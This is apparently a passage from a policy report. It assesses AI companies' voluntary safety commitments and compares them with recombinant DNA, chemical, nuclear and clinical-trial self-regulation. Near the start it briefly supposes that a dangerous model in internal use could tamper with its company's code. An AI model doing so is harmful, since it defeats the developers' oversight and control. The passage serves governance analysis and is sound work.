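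The last of these rules deals with a weakness that the Future of Life Institute had criticised in July. OpenAI had disclosed that its own staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. A dangerous model could do harm during that period, for instance by tampering with the company's code. OpenAI's new reviews come earlier, but they are internal.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its most valuable work without waiting for its rivals. But one lasted 11 days and the other two weeks. Anthropic's old policy could have required a pause for as long as it took to develop adequate safeguards, which might have been months or years, so OpenAI's example is only partial evidence against Anthropic's argument about competition. OpenAI also chose when to stop and when to resume, and most of what the public knows about the pauses comes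 from the company.

By mid-2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they would support a wider slowdown or pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each would do so only if several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time and on terms that others could verify.

### Three dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak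 said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job.

Both accounts could be partly true. An AI company has good reasons to control sensitive information, since details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and a researcher can break confidentiality rules while raising a real concern. Outsiders can't judge whether the punishment was fair without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share.

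No regulator checks voluntary commitments, so the public learns of breaches mainly from employees or from outside evaluators such as METR. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, broken promises at OpenAI will be harder to discover, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Of the nine companies in the July index, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy, but the graders found that OpenAI's record did not match its policy.

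### Promises that became law

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). The European Union, California and New York have since made parts of the commitments compulsory. Anthropic counts this as a success of its original policy, which it had hoped would shape later laws.

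The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, under which it must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Mistral has no public framework, perhaps because the code allows it to submit one to the AI Office without publishing it.

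California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models that only their own staff use. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act has similar publication requirements.

These laws now require the developers they cover to write a framework, which six of the Seoul signatories apparently declined to do. In California, developers that break certain promises now face a financial penalty as well as embarrassment. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the laws had some effect before anyone enforced them.

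But California's approach lets companies write much of the standard they must meet. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so the threat of a fine gives companies a reason to be vague. The law also did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Anthropic now keeps a separate document for its legal duties and can therefore revise its voluntary policy without changing what it tells regulators. The maximum fine is small for companies of this size. Anthropic gave up a contract worth 200 times as much when it refused to lift its limits on military use.

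### The deadlines of the new accord

When six companies signed the White House accord in September, it had no dates. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". After a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December, the companies agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

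| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check whether the company is complying |

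This is more precise than the 2023 commitments, which named no dates. In January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. Hiring one would be a change for some of them. When Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' plans for outside review in 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each got 10%, while OpenAI got 50% and Anthropic 75%.

The commitments remain voluntary, however, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The value of an audit will also depend on its scope. Anthropic's 2025 framework promised a yearly outside review but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor could therefore confirm that the company had run every test on its list without assessing whether the tests were any good.

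The White House was also considering giving the accord legal force in September, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In October the task force asked one of its vice-chairs, Emil Michael, to set up a system for reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). If companies have to use it, the government could learn about some failures without relying on employees to risk their jobs. Amazon and Microsoft signed both the 2023 and Seoul commitments but are not among the accord's six signatories.

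## How far does this record carry over to safety commitments?

Corrections in machine learning tended to last when they required little sacrifice, when outsiders could check them, and when someone could turn away people who didn't comply. Most AI safety commitments lack at least one of these features, so we should expect companies to weaken or drop many of them. Events so far fit this expectation. Most companies published a safety policy, which requires little sacrifice and is visible, while several weakened the promise to pause, which would require a large sacrifice and is hard to check.

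That is a weak test, because the pattern comes from fourteen famous cases and both outcomes were already public. The differences between companies and researchers are more informative, as is the history of other fields where scientists or industries policed themselves.

### How AI companies differ from researchers

A conference can reject a paper that breaks its rules, but nobody has that power over what an AI company sells. A company can also rewrite its own promises, which an author can't do with a conference's rules. Both differences make safety commitments more likely to weaken over time. But a company's managers can bind thousands of employees with one decision, and newspapers can single the company out. Public exposure should therefore work better on AI companies than it did on the scattered users of withdrawn datasets.

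The higher costs push strongly towards erosion. Sharing code takes some work, whereas a company that pauses could lose its lead. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains why even companies that fear a disaster may do too little to prevent one. An accident at one AI developer could ruin the reputation of all of them, but the careless developer bears only part of that loss. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, which he says did not fund the research.)

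Suppose a disaster at any one of five companies would cost each of them $10 billion. One company could spend $3 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. That would save the company $1 billion on average, so it would lose money on the precaution. The five companies together would save $5 billion, so the precaution is worth its price to them as a group. The public would gain too, but the company doesn't count that gain unless a court or regulator makes it pay for the harm.

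The small number of companies, however, makes safety commitments easier to check. Finding out who used a few datasets meant reading hundreds of papers, while a handful of journalists can follow every major model release. This helps much less with promises about what happens inside a company, such as who can copy a model's weights, because that information isn't public the way papers are.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so a commitment to withhold dangerous models works only if nearly everyone complies. A face dataset gets far less use if 90% of authors stop using it, but a dangerous model becomes available to everyone if nine out of ten companies withhold theirs and the tenth publishes a similar one. Trout applies the term "unilateralist's curse" to this situation, because the developer who most underestimates the danger decides for everyone. If each of ten developers had an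 independent 5% chance of wrongly judging such a model safe, the chance that at least one would release it would be about 40%. The real figure would be lower if developers use similar tests and so tend to make the same mistakes. Irreversibility also gives governments a reason to step in before a release, and they could become the missing gatekeeper.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. *Trust in Science* describes a letter that a group of them published in 1974, asking colleagues to hold off on two types of experiment. One type put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into pieces of DNA that copy themselves. The other joined such self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

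The pause was meant to last only until an international conference could assess the risks, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. That conference met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that individual scientists, not governments, organised it. The participants partly lifted the pause and agreed that the precautions for an experiment should match its estimated risk.

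In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment. Within two years, enforceable rules had replaced a voluntary pause. The guidelines applied to institutions that took federal money for such research, as *Pathogen Security* explains, so a university that broke them risked its funding.

Private companies without federal grants fell outside the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, and the federal government imposed no regulations on the technique. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) shows that this gap mattered because commercial work soon made up at least 95% of the technique's use. Cities filled part of the gap. In the summer of 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, stopped all recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a board of residents to judge the danger. The board's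 recommendations went further than the NIH guidelines. By 2024, some ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules.

Biotechnology companies came to welcome these local rules because predictable requirements made it easier to raise money and build. They had also learned how damaging public alarm could be. In 1982, while Biogen was negotiating with Cambridge over a production plant, one of its technicians poured five gallons of modified bacteria down a sink, and the company's president ended up sampling water from the sewers.

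Asilomar is the closest precedent for a pause in AI development, but the pause in recombinant DNA research was a much smaller commitment. It covered a short list of experiments, all researchers were to stop together, and it had a planned end. Nobody was yet selling a product made with the technique. The case offers some support for a joint, brief and precisely defined pause, but it is little evidence of whether one company would stop while its rivals carried on.

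### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry made promises that look much more like AI companies' safety frameworks. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. In 1989 the industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, six codes containing more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

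*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little the codes demanded. Members had to keep reducing waste, but each company decided by how much, so it could comply by using less office paper. Every company assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for falling short.

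To find out whether the programme reduced pollution, King and Lenox used a government inventory of the toxic emissions that factories must report. They followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying the programme did damage.

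Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, were less cautious. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. This might happen because, as King and Lenox had suggested, membership can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careless companies look careful and relieves the pressure on them to improve.

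The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied, so anyone who looked only at members would have thought the program worked. The same mistake is easy to make with AI companies because most of the leading ones made the promises, leaving few others for comparison.

From 2005 the association required certification by outsiders. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect. One possible reason is that the codes mostly concerned procedures, which a company can follow without emitting less. The programme still exists, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that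 members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, we can't tell whether the programme caused the reduction.

There is some evidence that Responsible Care did better at preventing accidents, which King and Lenox did not measure. Companies may have followed the codes more faithfully where their own property was at risk, since explosions wreck their plants but the neighbours breathe most of the emissions. Protecting model weights from theft is similar to preventing accidents, because a stolen model also costs its owner money.

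### Nuclear inspections with money behind them

US nuclear power companies built a much stronger system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In its 2011 report, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how the institute worked.

A team of about 20 people spent two weeks inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Many of the inspectors were on loan from power companies, but never from the one under inspection. The institute graded every site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and read out the grades. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

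The companies also insured their plants through a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, that charged less for sites with good grades. A company that left the institute would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and none had ever tried.

Finally, the institute could call on a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In the 1980s its inspectors found serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some workers slept on the job. The regulator shut the plant down. When the owner proposed a recovery plan, a panel convened by the institute condemned it, and several of the owner's top executives lost their jobs.

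The oil spill commission reported that emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades and that the industry's collective radiation accident rate fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. But every nuclear power company belonged to the institute, so there were no non-members for comparison, and the regulator was also overseeing the industry throughout. The evidence that this system worked is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution.

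The public never saw the institute's grades. If the inspections worked, it was because the people who saw the results, including rival executives, the insurer and sometimes the regulator, could act on them. A safety commitment may therefore last even if the public cannot check it, as long as someone with power over the company can.

King and Lenox point out that the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the regulator could punish offenders. AI also has few leading companies, but they compete fiercely. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety group, could be the start of an institute like the nuclear industry's but has a very long way to go. He argues that the best insurer would be a mutual that covers a few major developers against catastrophes, and that it probably won't form unless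 governments require such insurance.

Ordinary insurance does not seem to be enough. Nuclear plant owners already had liability insurance before the Three Mile Island accident, and in 1975 Congress also required them all to help pay for any very large accident after it happened. They still founded no effective institute until after Three Mile Island.

The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who draw on domestic nuclear safety are quite optimistic about adapting it to AI. One proposal they take from it would require developers to show that certain risks stay below a set threshold. That optimism makes more sense for regulation than for voluntary promises, since nuclear companies had to satisfy a regulator that could close their plants.

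### Trial registration and the journals next door

Medical researchers could once leave a trial unpublished if they disliked the result, or publish only the favourable outcomes. Registering a trial publicly before the first patient joins lets others see what is missing. In September 2004 a committee of leading medical journal editors announced that their journals would refuse unregistered trials. Bhatt (2008) recalls in *Registration of clinical trials* that drug companies and researchers first resisted, fearing extra work and damage to competition, and then registered in large numbers.

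Part of the rush was brief. At one Japanese registry, registrations peaked around the September 2005 deadline for trials already under way. They then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*.

*Registration of published randomized trials* (Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois, 2018) combined 40 studies covering 8,773 trials and estimated that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. The rise wasn't due to the journals alone, because a US law required registration for many trials from 2007, and other countries and funders adopted similar policies.

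Timing was a bigger problem, since researchers had registered only about 20% of the trials before the first patient joined. Registering late defeats much of the purpose, because researchers may already know the results when they write down what they planned to measure. *Registration of randomized controlled trials in nursing journals* reports that even in the five journals that founded the committee, researchers gave a registration number for 96% of 698 trials but had registered only 60% in time. Researchers followed the visible part of the rule best, as developers did with model cards.

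Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, followed 176 trials submitted to that journal between 2019 and 2021 that had not been properly registered. Of these, 155 (88%) were eventually published, 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow the same registration rule. Only about one in six of the published papers explicitly disclosed the problem. *The BMJ* had also asked authors whether they had registered in advance. Of the 72 who had registered late and answered the question, 60 wrongly said yes.

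A gatekeeper achieves less when people can go to a different one. A researcher turned away by *The BMJ* could try another journal, and police forces that could no longer buy face recognition from Amazon bought it elsewhere. Likewise, an AI company that fails one auditor may be able to hire another. Still, more trials are now registered on time. Blanco and colleagues cite more recent studies in which 59% of rheumatology trials and 69% of Swiss trials had met the deadline. A rule that some people evade can apparently raise standards over twenty years, but AI companies expect to build far more dangerous models well within that time.

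### Do voluntary promises lead to law or delay it?

Anthropic and others see voluntary promises as a first step towards law. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies can try out different ways of keeping a promise before a government settles on one. Such promises can also survive a change of government. The US government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the 2023 White House commitments, though leaving them in place placed no burden on the companies.

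Trial registration is good evidence for this view, since Congress acted only three years after the editors' announcement. Parts of AI companies' commitments have also become law. One reply is that the medical editors restricted authors, whereas AI companies write their own restrictions. A law based on those commitments may have the same weaknesses.

On the other side, the oil spill commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but can't replace it. Its main example was the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards for the oil industry and was also the industry's chief lobbyist. For years the institute favoured voluntary practices and resisted a rule requiring every offshore operator to have a full safety management system. The US government introduced the rule only after the 2010 blowout, though Britain had adopted a similar approach almost two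 decades earlier.

The commission gives two more examples. In 2004 the US financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It ended the programme four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to prepare for a fall in house prices. Electricity companies had a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

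These examples don't establish that the voluntary schemes delayed the law. Political opposition had already blocked regulation of coal ash, and the bank programme covered an area that Congress had left unregulated. Without the schemes, there might have been no oversight. The commission also picked its examples as warnings, so they can't show how often such schemes fail. The strongest case for delay is the oil industry, where the same organisation promoted voluntary practices and fought the rule.

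Some scientists would count delaying legislation as a success. *Pathogen Security* credits biologists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting first, and argues that guidelines are easier to update than laws as scientists learn more about the risks. That is an advantage in a field that changes quickly. But the biologists' guidelines did not bind the private companies that soon did most of the work, and AI commitments with a similar gap would not bind developers who had not signed them.

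Each side seems to be right about different promises. Promises to publish a safety framework became law in several places, but four companies weakened their promises to pause while those laws were being developed. It may matter more whether a government is ready to act when companies fail. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, finds that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation. Trout cites a similar argument about the nuclear industry. If this is right, companies that persuade a government to accept promises instead of a law also remove one of their main reasons to keep those promises.

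### What to expect by the end of 2028

The predictions below assume that no new law requires the practice and that no major AI accident happens first. Either would change companies' incentives, so the outcome would be weak evidence about voluntary promises.

| Promise | What the record leads one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish test results | Reports keep appearing with major models, but most companies leave out or delay some results on dangerous abilities | Most leading companies publish these results on release day for every major model, or several stop publishing reports |
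| Outside audits | Companies hire auditors, who mostly check procedures, and no audit holds up a release | An auditor publicly fails a company, or a company delays a model because of an audit |
| Secure weights | Companies protect weights against ordinary thieves but publish no outside tests of that protection | At least three leading companies publish such tests, including failures |
| Restricted release | Companies relax the limits on an ability within a year of an open-weight model matching it | A company keeps the limits for longer, or drops them while it is still well ahead |
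| Pausing | No leading company stops training its best models for more than three months while its rivals continue | One does |

Commitments to publish should last best because publishing takes little effort and is easy to see, but companies choose what to include. If the next Foundation Model Transparency Index finds that at least seven of 13 companies publish risk tests when a model comes out, up from four in 2025, that would be evidence against the prediction.

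The evidence on audits is mixed. Certification had no measurable effect on chemical plants' emissions, but nuclear inspections seem to have helped when an insurer and a regulator acted on them. The prediction therefore applies to audits that only the company and its board see. If an insurer set its prices by the results, or a government refused to buy from a company that failed, audits would probably change what companies do.

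Security is the hardest promise to judge from outside. Wang and colleagues gave 11 of 16 companies no points for it, though partly because companies disclosed little. Companies have their own reasons to protect an expensive model from theft, so they will probably spend a good deal on security. But those reasons may not justify the cost of stopping a hostile government, and much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. A single theft would prove little, since a capable state might defeat even a company that had kept its promise.

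The prediction about restricted release is the least certain, because the current form of the practice is new. Restricting a model costs companies little, because they can sell a version with stronger safeguards to everyone else. But the restriction protects much less once an open-weight model catches up to the restricted one. To test the prediction, someone outside the companies would have to run the same hacking tests on the restricted model and the best open-weight model.

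Short pauses after an incident, like OpenAI's two in 2026, are consistent with the prediction about pausing, because the company decides when they end. The biologists' example at Asilomar suggests that a joint pause is more likely to succeed. If the leading companies agreed to stop a short list of training runs until a fixed date, and could check on one another, most of them would probably comply. If such a pause collapsed before that date, it would show that the biologists' example is a poor guide to AI companies.
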